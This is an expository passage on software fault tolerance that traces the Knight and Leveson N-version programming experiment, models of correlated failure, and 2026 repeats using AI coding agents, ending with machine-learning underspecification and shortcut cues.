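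Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. To work out how many to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson took each program's observed failure rate pᵢ and calculated the probability that no program fails on an input, P₀, and that exactly one does, P₁:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability that two or more fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n = 1,000,000 inputs, the number of coincident failures K should be close to nP, which is about 126. The test measures the distance from that prediction in standard deviations:

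z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)) = 100.5

A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The z-test counts an input once no matter how many programs fail on it, so it understates how much the failures cluster. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs. The average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs, compared with 0.36 expected under independence.

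Shared teachers explain little of the overlap in failures. Pairs of programs from different universities failed together on about 11 inputs on average, compared with about 15 for pairs from the same university. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that one of the Virginia programs got wrong.

The million inputs were random cases of the same problem that the 200 admission tests covered, so the experiment measured rare failures on familiar kinds of input, not off-distribution failures. Knight and Leveson regarded each input as an unusual radar event, though, and estimated that a million of them would take about twenty years to occur in service.

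### What the programmers got wrong

The programs contained 45 faults. Four students made the same mistake, comparing the cosines of two angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of small angles are nearly equal (0.9998 for 1° and 0.9994 for 2°), and the comparison routine that every student had to use ignored small differences. These programs therefore gave the wrong answer in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs, so programs can share a misconception and still rarely fail together because of it.

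Another shared mistake caused more joint failures. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times. The counts differed because the surrounding code differed, but all 37 of the second program's failures were on inputs that the first also got wrong.

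Other faults each appeared in only one program. In a function call that needed the coordinates of three points, one student typed y[i] instead of y[j], which gave the second point the first point's y-coordinate. This one error caused 1,297 failures, more than most of the programs had in total.

A preliminary count showed that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, so programmers make mistakes in the same places. Or programmers may also make many unique mistakes, but compilers and testing catch those more easily. A programmer who forgets the 180° case in the program is likely to forget it in the tests too.

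Independently written programs can fail on the same inputs because of different mistakes. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) reports that many of the faults behind these coincident failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this can happen. They consider all the programs that people might write for one specification, each with some probability that a team would write it. They define the difficulty of an input x, θ(x), as the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on x.

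Now draw two programs separately. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)², just as independence requires. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the rate that matters is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so two programs that failed independently would both fail at a rate of E[θ]². The joint failure rate exceeds this by the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input that occurs is equally difficult. When the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail too.

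Suppose 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0. A single program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, 100 times the 0.001² = 0.000001 expected if they failed independently. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.1. A beta factor of 10% would give practically the same joint rate, although here the programs need not share any faults.

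The table keeps the average failure rate at 0.001 and concentrates the difficulty in fewer and fewer inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on those inputs | One program fails | Both of two fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 0.125% | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.00112 |

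In the bottom row, most programs get the hard inputs wrong, so they outvote the few that get them right, and three programs do worse than one. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting cannot do harm on average as long as θ never exceeds 0.5, but it may help less than independence would imply. In one of their hypothetical populations, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input has θ above 0.1. Pushing the failure rate below one in a billion there takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ for real software, so these distributions are guesses.

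The structure of a task can also make some inputs harder than others. Bishop describes error masking, which he and colleagues found in programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. An output was "yes" if any one of several conditions held. If a program got one condition wrong, the error could change the output only when all the other conditions were false. Two programs with different internal errors would both look correct most of the time and fail on the same few inputs. If those inputs make up 1% of the total, the programs fail together about 100 times as often as independence predicts, as in the table's second row. The anti-missile specification has many such conditions, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case.

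The model can also describe a change in conditions. Suppose the hard 1% of inputs are radar echoes in heavy rain, and the system moves somewhere rainy enough that these echoes make up half of all inputs. If θ stays at 0.1 on them, the joint failure rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.005, a fiftyfold increase. The rate expected under independence rises faster, to 0.0025, so the programs now fail together only twice as often as they would if their failures were independent. If every input were a heavy-rain echo, the failures would be independent, but the programs would fail together on 1% of inputs, 100 times as often as at first. A low failure correlation on difficult inputs therefore doesn't mean that two systems have become safer as a pair.

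The calculation requires knowing θ for rain. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ for any one input takes many independently written programs, and a project that can afford only two or three will never have enough. It is also impossible to say how often unforeseen inputs will occur.

Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that redundant hardware components also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, whenever their failure probability varies with operating conditions. For example, two pumps might both be more likely to fail in a heatwave.

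### When teams use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams draw from the same population of programs, as if they differed only by luck. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams follow different methods. A manager might require different programming languages, algorithms or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance:

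P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

When failures are rare, it is difficult to make two programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. Suppose methods A and B each produce programs that fail with probability 0.1 on a hard 1% of inputs and never fail on the rest. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, a program from A and a program from B never fail together. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the joint failure rate is 0.00005, which is 50 times the rate under independence. To do better than independence, the methods must share less than 1% of their hard inputs.

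Faults in different programs sometimes coincide less often than they would by chance. In the reactor programs, the dependence between pairs of faults ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. In the strongly negative pairs, one program's fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two were never wrong at once. Nobody had planned this difference. The results were less encouraging where managers did impose a difference. Bishop found that the choice of programming language had little to do with how many faults the versions shared.

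*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the same models to cover debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If all the teams fix the faults that one set of tests reveals, the faults left in every version will be ones those tests miss.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for several years. They argued mainly that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise instead of N-version programming as UCLA had developed it. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the procedure in UCLA's own papers and had produced better programs. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27%. They conceded that this comparison may be unfair, since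 the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

Joseph called 200 tests completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that such software needs more testing, but said that the 200 tests were only a condition for entering the experiment and that the students had already tested their own programs. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

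The critics also thought the task was too small to allow real diversity. Its specification was six pages long and one student had needed only 327 lines of code, while a later UCLA flight-control experiment had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. According to the reply, both tasks are tiny by industrial standards, and UCLA's specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left its programmers less freedom to differ. This answers the comparison with UCLA, but not the broader concern that a 500-line program may not represent large systems. Knight and Leveson had already said that their result might not extend to other applications.

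Another objection concerned how Knight and Leveson defined failure. They counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that only matching wrong outputs can make the voter select a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no usable output has also failed. Which definition is right depends on the application. The Gothenburg railway could turn its signals red when its programs disagreed, so differing wrong outputs caused only a delay, but an aircraft that needs continuous control has no comparable safe state.

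The critics claimed that the UCLA flight-control experiment had produced different results, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance. But counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. As the cosine mistake shows, identical faults can cause failures on different inputs, and unrelated faults can cause failures on the same ones. UCLA had not published the failure rates that a test of independence requires. By 1990, a larger NASA project, whose researchers included Kelly, had run such a test on 20 new programs and also rejected independence. This largely settles the narrow question of whether independence can be assumed, in favour of Knight and Leveson.

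### Whether a second program is worth the money

Voting can still improve reliability despite both results. From the original counts, an average trio of Knight and Leveson's programs would fail about 19 times less often than an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the trio would fail about 640 times less often. Trios varied widely, however, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

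*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports on the NASA project, which used a more realistic task. Graduate students at four universities wrote programs that estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) traces the coincident failures to both related and unrelated errors. Bishop describes one case in which two dissimilar faults in the module that detects broken sensors both tended to show up when a sensor's status changed.

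Estimates of how much voting reduced failures in the NASA project vary widely. Bishop gives a factor of 4 for the average trio, the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of 30, and a later reanalysis puts it between 80 and 330. The sources also give different rates of failure for a single program. Bishop's account of the spread is more informative than any of the averages, because a buyer gets only one trio. Between 60% and 80% of trios masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while a tenth of trios cut failures by 20% or less.

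*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports a repeat of the NASA task with a corrected specification. Thirty-four teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the programs in 2002, and each program had to pass about 1,200 tests, six times as many as Knight and Leveson required. Thirty of the programs never failed on 100,000 further inputs. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, compared with about 63 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently.

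This apparent independence, which Knight and Leveson did not find, arises partly because two deviations from chance roughly cancel in the total. One pair of programs failed together on 25 inputs, compared with 8 expected by chance, while another pair never failed together, compared with 17 expected. With only four faulty programs, the experiment can't show whether better specifications and more testing generally remove the dependence.

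Cai and colleagues also calculate that trios were about 15,000 times as reliable as single programs, but this figure is too high. They divide the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible trios, as if each pair of programs belonged to only one trio, when each pair belongs to 32. Correcting for this gives a gain of about 460 times, still far more than in the earlier experiments.

Whether such a gain justifies the cost depends on what else the money could buy. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions are more reliable than one good one, and cheaper in the long run where failures are costly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, questioned Hatton's assumption that voting keeps multiplying reliability as the individual programs improve. If testing mostly removes faults unique to one program,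 better programs could share a larger proportion of their remaining faults. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion from Hatton in 2001, almost always preferring one reliable program to three that vote when the budget and schedule are fixed.

Aircraft makers also disagreed. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. If the requirements are wrong, every version that follows them will be wrong in the same way, and voting among the versions will not reveal the error.

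Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have since made code cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions of a program written to one specification. In 2026, researchers repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the students.

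## Whether programs written by different AI agents fail independently

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run code and correct its own errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 anti-missile specification to five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The systems ran 23 models, and each model wrote one program in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal, for 69 programs in total. The agents received the original document word for word, 15 worked examples and a routine for comparing numbers, but no hint about which algorithms to use.

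A program again had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the 21 rejections, only 4 were for a wrong answer. Another 5 programs crashed immediately, and in the other 12 cases the agent never delivered the required program. The agents got no chance to repair a rejected program, as Shape of Code points out.

On one million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs, and the average program failed on 387, compared with 702 for the students' programs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test gives z = 29.2, which is more than enough to reject independence but well below the 1986 value of 100.5.

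The lower z is misleading, because the agents' failures were more alike than the students'. The test does not measure how many programs share a failure, and the worst program accounts for about three quarters of the 115 expected coincidences. The average pair of agent programs failed together on about 57 inputs, compared with 0.1 expected under independence. For the students' programs, the figures were 13 and 0.36.

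### The same 419 inputs

| Programs | Number admitted | Coincident failures expected | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |

Ron and colleagues don't explain why 419 appears three times, but the reason follows from their other counts. All the programs ran on the same million inputs. Sixteen of them, spread over the three languages, failed on the same 419 inputs and no others. Two more, including the worst program, failed on those 419 and on further inputs of their own. Each language has at least five of these 18 programs, so each language shows the same 419 coincident failures. The other ten coincident failures come from one Pascal and one Python program that failed on the same ten inputs.

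Programs written by different agents also often fail on the same inputs. Correlation is undefined when either program never fails, and excluding those cases leaves 158 pairs of programs from different agents. In 87 of these pairs (55%), both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, which is only slightly below the 65% share for pairs from the same agent.

None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI Codex failed on any input. If the 18 programs with the shared error were a random sample of the 48, the chance that none came from Codex would be about 0.2%. That figure is too low because several of the 11 came from the same model and so aren't independent, but it suggests that the choice of developer can matter even when most choices lead to the same mistake.

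### The wrong circle

The shared failures come from conditions 9 and 14 of the specification's 15 conditions. Condition 9 is met when some set of three radar points cannot fit inside or on a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 adds a second circle to the same test. To check these conditions correctly, a program has to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three.

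The smallest circle enclosing three points is the circle through all three, unless they form a triangle with an angle of more than 90°. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) encloses them, but the circle through all three has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 8, the points fit in a circle of that size, but a program that wrongly uses the circle through all three reports that they don't.

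The error changes the result only if the specified radius lies between the two values, and even then another set of points may mask it. The condition is true if any set of three cannot fit in a circle of that radius, so one set that really doesn't fit makes the faulty program's answer correct. Such masking may also explain why the Rust programs never failed on condition 2, which applies the same circle test to consecutive points. With 100 points, condition 2 checks 98 sets of three, while conditions 9 and 14 use points a specified number of places apart, which can leave only one set to check.

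A program with this error fails on 419 inputs in a million, so it has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. An engineer would need about 7,100 tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

Programs with the error fail on the same inputs because they share a wrong formula, which gives the same wrong radius in any language. The students' cosine mistake seldom made programs fail together, because its effect depended on rounding.

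Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions are hard rather than ambiguous, since Knight and Leveson's wording makes clear what the program must check. For the angle conditions, by contrast, the specification explicitly allows a program to measure the angle between two lines in either direction. The results agree in exact arithmetic, but the comparison routine rounds to six significant digits. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured in the opposite direction from the reference program and were therefore counted as failing in borderline cases.

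*Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994), by researchers at the software-verification company ORA, raised this objection to the original experiment. It points out that two sound programs can disagree in marginal cases because they round differently, and it questions whether some of the students' programs were faulty at all. The objection doesn't apply to the circle error, because rounding can't change a radius of 5 into 13.

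### What voting removed

The 48 programs form 17,296 possible trios. Ron and colleagues calculated how each trio would do by majority vote and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The vote had no failures in 11,844 trios, or 68%, compared with 56% of single programs.

Voting removed almost every failure except the shared ones. Of the 387 failures of an average program, about 230 were outside the 419 shared inputs, and voting reduced these to almost zero. The other 157 were on the shared inputs, and voting reduced them only to 131. A trio fails on all 419 inputs if at least two of its programs have the circle error, which is true of 5,406 trios. A randomly chosen program has a 37.5% chance of having the error. With a vote among three randomly chosen programs, the chance of getting the error is still 31%, and with five it would be about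 27%.

If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, an average trio would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million, and voting would have cut failures by a factor of more than 1,000 instead of 3. For the students' trios, voting cut failures by a factor of about 19, to roughly 37 inputs in a million. The agents' programs were better than the students' on average, but the agents' trios failed more often. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs.

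In the difficulty model, θ is about 0.375 on these 419 inputs, below the value of 0.5 at which voting starts to do harm. But θ depends heavily on which agents took part. The Codex programs had no failures for voting to remove, while voting within a group where most programs had the circle error would have made the results worse. Each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so the experiment can't show whether the same agent would make the same mistake on a second attempt.

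### From one problem to 224

A single mistake can dominate an experiment that uses only one specification, as it did in this one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, with three styles of instruction and five attempts at each combination. The study then ran the 59% of programs that passed three basic tests on about ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input the rules allow.

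For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and the other fails 5, they would share 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures on average by chance. If they share all 4, that is about 2.4 standard deviations above chance. Across the study, pairs averaged 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases.

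Most of the rise on edge cases comes from the larger number of tests, rather than from programs becoming more alike as inputs get harder. With T tests, this measure equals the correlation multiplied by √(T − 1). If every problem had 10 ordinary tests and 20.6 edge cases, the two averages would correspond to correlations of about 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on edge cases. The correlation is therefore already high on ordinary inputs and increases only modestly on edge cases.

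To measure the benefit of voting, the study divides the actual gain in reliability by the gain that independence would have allowed:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − reliability of one program) / (reliability if independent − reliability of one program)

A program or group counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Averaged over problems, reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Voting achieved 0.43 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.44 with five.

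| What the programs have in common | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| More than one model | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and asking one model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The best-matched pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS programs had a reliability of 0.98, which fell to 0.97 when they were combined with programs by GPT-4.1-mini, another strong model. Stronger models generally shared fewer failures with other models, but programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

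*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) is more favourable to mixing models. Two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, each tended to repeat the same wrong program behaviour across attempts, but that behaviour often differed between the two models. This is compatible with the results of Nogueira and colleagues, because they recorded which tests a program failed but did not compare the wrong outputs.

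Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. For one problem, which asks whether values on a grid are connected, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests. But most of them shared the same flaw: they relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored its layout. On another problem, 254 programs timed out on large inputs because they repeated a calculation that a direct formula could replace. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

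In the grid problem, a count of shared failures can understate what the programs have in common. For the students' programs, such a count would overstate it, because unrelated faults made programs fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, attribute this to special cases that cause trouble in several parts of a solution.

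Choosing a second agent from a different company may also add little when that agent writes tests instead of another program. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small services and asked agents to write tests that would expose them. Tests from a new agent without the first agent's notes caught more faults than the first agent's own tests. Using a new agent from another company brought no further improvement.

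### Programs by people and programs by models

If models share mistakes, pairing a model's program with a human's might be more reliable than pairing it with another model's. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They used three contest problems for which people had submitted thousands of programs before language models were in common use, and had fourteen models write programs for the same problems. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed. This suits a reactor shutdown that either program can trigger, but not a system that has to choose between two conflicting answers.

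Whether people and models failed on the same inputs depended on the problem and the models. One problem gives two whole numbers and asks for the longest run of a certain calculation starting from any number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, about 43% of the human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs did. The tests pair every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50, and exactly 3,725 of these pairs have the larger number first, so many people had probably assumed that the smaller number comes first. The smaller open-weight models had trouble with the same number of inputs and closely matched the human pattern. On this problem, pairing a person's program with a commercial model's would therefore have helped far more than pairing it with a small model's.

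The models did worse on the second problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial. On 98 of the 99 inputs, more than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed, while programs written by people failed that often on only four. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models got the output format wrong, which makes a program fail however easy the arithmetic is. On the third problem, failure rates for people and models varied widely from input to input.

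Pairing one human program with one AI program usually reduced failures more than pairing two of the same kind. To measure the reduction, Almeida and colleagues divide a single program's failure rate by the pair's, after discarding the less reliable programs until the average failure rate reaches a chosen level. At a level of 1 in 10,000 on the problem with two numbers, the ratio was 168 for two human programs, 3,345 for two AI programs and 6,342 for a mixed pair. If the programs failed independently, the ratio would be 10,000. In some comparisons, mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

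These ratios can be large for reasons unrelated to diversity. Suppose 1% of the programs in a pool contain an identical bug that affects 1 input in 1,000, and the rest are perfect. The average failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Two randomly drawn programs both contain the bug in 1 of 10,000 draws, so a pair fails 100 times less often than a single program, even though every faulty program has the same bug. At the lowest failure rates, few faulty programs remain, and a single bug can determine the ratio. For a human program paired with one by an open-weight model, the ratio reached 2.9 million, which Almeida and colleagues call deceptive.

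The same caution applies to their finding that changing the programming language makes AI programs much more diverse. A C++ program paired with a Java program reached a ratio of 44,378 at a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, more than twice the ratio expected if the two failed independently. The broader evidence favours a small effect. On Nogueira and colleagues' 224 problems, mixing languages raised the effectiveness of voting only from 0.37 to 0.44, and in the repeat of the 1986 experiment the circle error appeared in all three languages.

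### Unusual inputs and unfamiliar tasks

All three studies examine programs that models wrote, not the mistakes models make when they answer questions themselves. A finished program follows fixed rules and handles inputs without the model. A shared bug shows that two models misunderstood the same task in the same way at least once while writing.

As in 1986, the test inputs, including the edge cases, were valid inputs for the problem that each program was written to solve. The tasks were also familiar to the models, so they did not test the models off-distribution. Knight and Leveson published their specification in 1986, and the contest problems had been online for years. The models may have learned the same flawed solutions from the same web pages, as Almeida and colleagues suspect.

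Nogueira and colleagues doubt that memorised solutions explain their correlations, since the strongest models, which should remember the most, shared the fewest failures with others. This is a reasonable argument against word-for-word copying, but a weaker one against a common poor choice of method, such as the textbook method for finding the circle through three points, which a model can learn without memorising any one program. To separate the effect of shared training data from that of task difficulty, researchers would have to vary what the models learn from or set a task with no published solutions, and none of the three studies did either.

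## How training leaves behaviour off-distribution undecided

The anti-missile programmers, human and AI, worked from a written specification that determined the correct output for almost every valid input. Developers who train a model have only examples and a test score, and many different models can fit the same examples and achieve the same score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define this problem formally. Let P be the training distribution, and let the risk R(f) be the average error of a model f on inputs from P. A training procedure picks one model from a large class, usually by making the error on the training examples as low as it can. If R_min is the lowest risk it can reach, and ε is a difference too small to matter, the candidates are

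F* = {models f that the procedure could return with R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many models. Test items also come from P, so all these models do about equally well on the test, even if they behave very differently on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues write only of "similar" risk and don't fix ε, so the size of F* depends on how large a difference in risk a developer will accept.

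D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe this problem as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those training enforces. The developer of a model that reads eye scans may want it to work with next year's camera. If all the training images come from older cameras, training enforces accuracy only on images from those cameras.

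### Faults that the data force on every model

Some off-distribution failures come instead from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case the ink carries extra information and the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. But a clinic that runs the model before a doctor has seen the patient will have no ink in its photographs. A second network trained on the same data would have the same fault.

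D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. It gives every model the same fault, whereas underspecification allows the faults to differ. Retraining helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a developer trains ten models that differ only through randomness in training. If all ten lose 20 points of accuracy in a new setting, the training data probably favour the fault. If some lose 2 points and others lose 40, the data did not determine how the models would behave there. Equal losses are weaker evidence than unequal ones, because the models could be failing at the same rate on different inputs, or could share a fault that comes from the training method.

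### Epidemics with the same beginning

In one of D'Amour and colleagues' examples, a forecaster has to predict the course of an epidemic from its early weeks. The forecaster already has the right equations and needs only two numbers. The number of infected people, I, changes according to

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D

N is the population and S is the number of people still susceptible. The transmission rate β is the number of people that one infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, S/N is close to 1, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D a day. We can estimate this difference from the early case counts, but not β and D separately.

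Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.3 a day, which doubles them about every 2.3 days. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days fits, since 0.5 − 1/5 = 0.3. A rate of 0.4 with 10 infectious days fits equally well, since 0.4 − 1/10 = 0.3. The equations imply that the share of the population infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

This gives 23% with 5 infectious days and 40% with 10. The table adds two more pairs that fit the same early data.

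| Transmission rate β | Days infectious D | Early growth per day | Infected at the peak | Never infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.3 | 8% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 23% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.35 | 20 | 0.3 | 58% | 0.1% |

Waiting a little longer for more case counts hardly helps to distinguish a 5-day infectious period from a 10-day one. Even when 5% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate is 0.275 a day with the shorter period and 0.280 with the longer, a difference that ordinary noise in reported cases would hide.

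A fitting program still has to return one pair of values. D'Amour and colleagues used gradient descent, which starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step to improve the fit. Once the growth rate is right, further adjustment doesn't improve the fit and the program stops, so the forecast depended on the initial guess for D. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using other evidence, such as observations of how long patients stay infectious. If they know that D is 5 days and growth is 0.3 a day, β must be 0.5.

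### Equal error, different weak points

The epidemic model has just two unknown numbers. D'Amour and colleagues also analyse a simple neural network, which can have more adjustable numbers than training examples. Its output is

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

The weights W are random and stay fixed, σ is a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts only θ. D'Amour and colleagues compare two such networks that differ only in their random W. They show that as the networks and the data grow in proportion, the two test errors become indistinguishable, yet their predictions differ nearly as much as that error allows. For either network, they can find a small constant that, when added to every input, roughly triples that network's error and barely affects the other's.

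Suppose, in a smaller example, that the right answer is always x₁, model A predicts x₁ + 0.1x₂, and model B predicts x₁ + 0.1x₃. If every input varies independently around 0 with a variance of 1, both models have a mean squared error of 0.01. Adding 1.41 (the square root of 2) to x₂ raises A's error to 0.01 × (1 + 2) = 0.03 and leaves B's at 0.01. Adding the same amount to x₃ instead would triple B's error. With 80 inputs, the input vector's length is typically about 9, so a shift of 1.41 is fairly small.

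D'Amour and colleagues choose the shift with full knowledge of the network it harms. A naturally occurring change, such as a new camera, might harm both networks or neither.

### Cues that come apart

Off-distribution failures often begin with cues that always occur together in training. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of birds, mostly photographed in nature, and cars, mostly photographed in cities. If a dataset has 500 birds, all in the countryside, and 500 cars, all in streets, a model that recognises shapes and one that recognises backgrounds both score 100%. But the shape model would label a pigeon on a pavement a bird, while the background model would label it a car. If 10 of the birds had been in streets, the background model would have scored 99%, and the data would have slightly favoured the shape model.

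Researchers call the background a shortcut because it predicts the label in training but isn't what the developers meant the model to recognise. Which cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Teney and colleagues point out that colour or texture may be the right cue for traffic signs. Two models that rely on background will both get the pigeon wrong. A model that relies on texture may get the pigeon right but mistake a feather duster for a bird.

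The same ambiguity affects much simpler models. A genetic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants. People inherit some variants together so often that one can stand in for another, but which variants go together can differ between populations. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different set of stand-ins. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their accuracy varied far more for non-British participants.

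Teney and colleagues looked for such hidden alternatives by training several models at once and penalising any pair whose outputs were sensitive to the same details of an image. They also steered the models away from meaningless patterns in individual pixels, which could easily have satisfied the penalty. Three of the resulting models, which answer questions about pictures, gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions while using different visual cues. For example, all three answered yes when asked whether a man in one picture was wearing glasses, but each relied on different parts of the image.

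This experiment shows that several rules fit the data, but not that standard training would find them all. Teney and colleagues needed the penalty because different starting weights alone don't always produce models that differ much. Their method also found useful cues that standard training had missed, which suggests that standard training favours some of the cues the data support over others.

### Different methods inside the network

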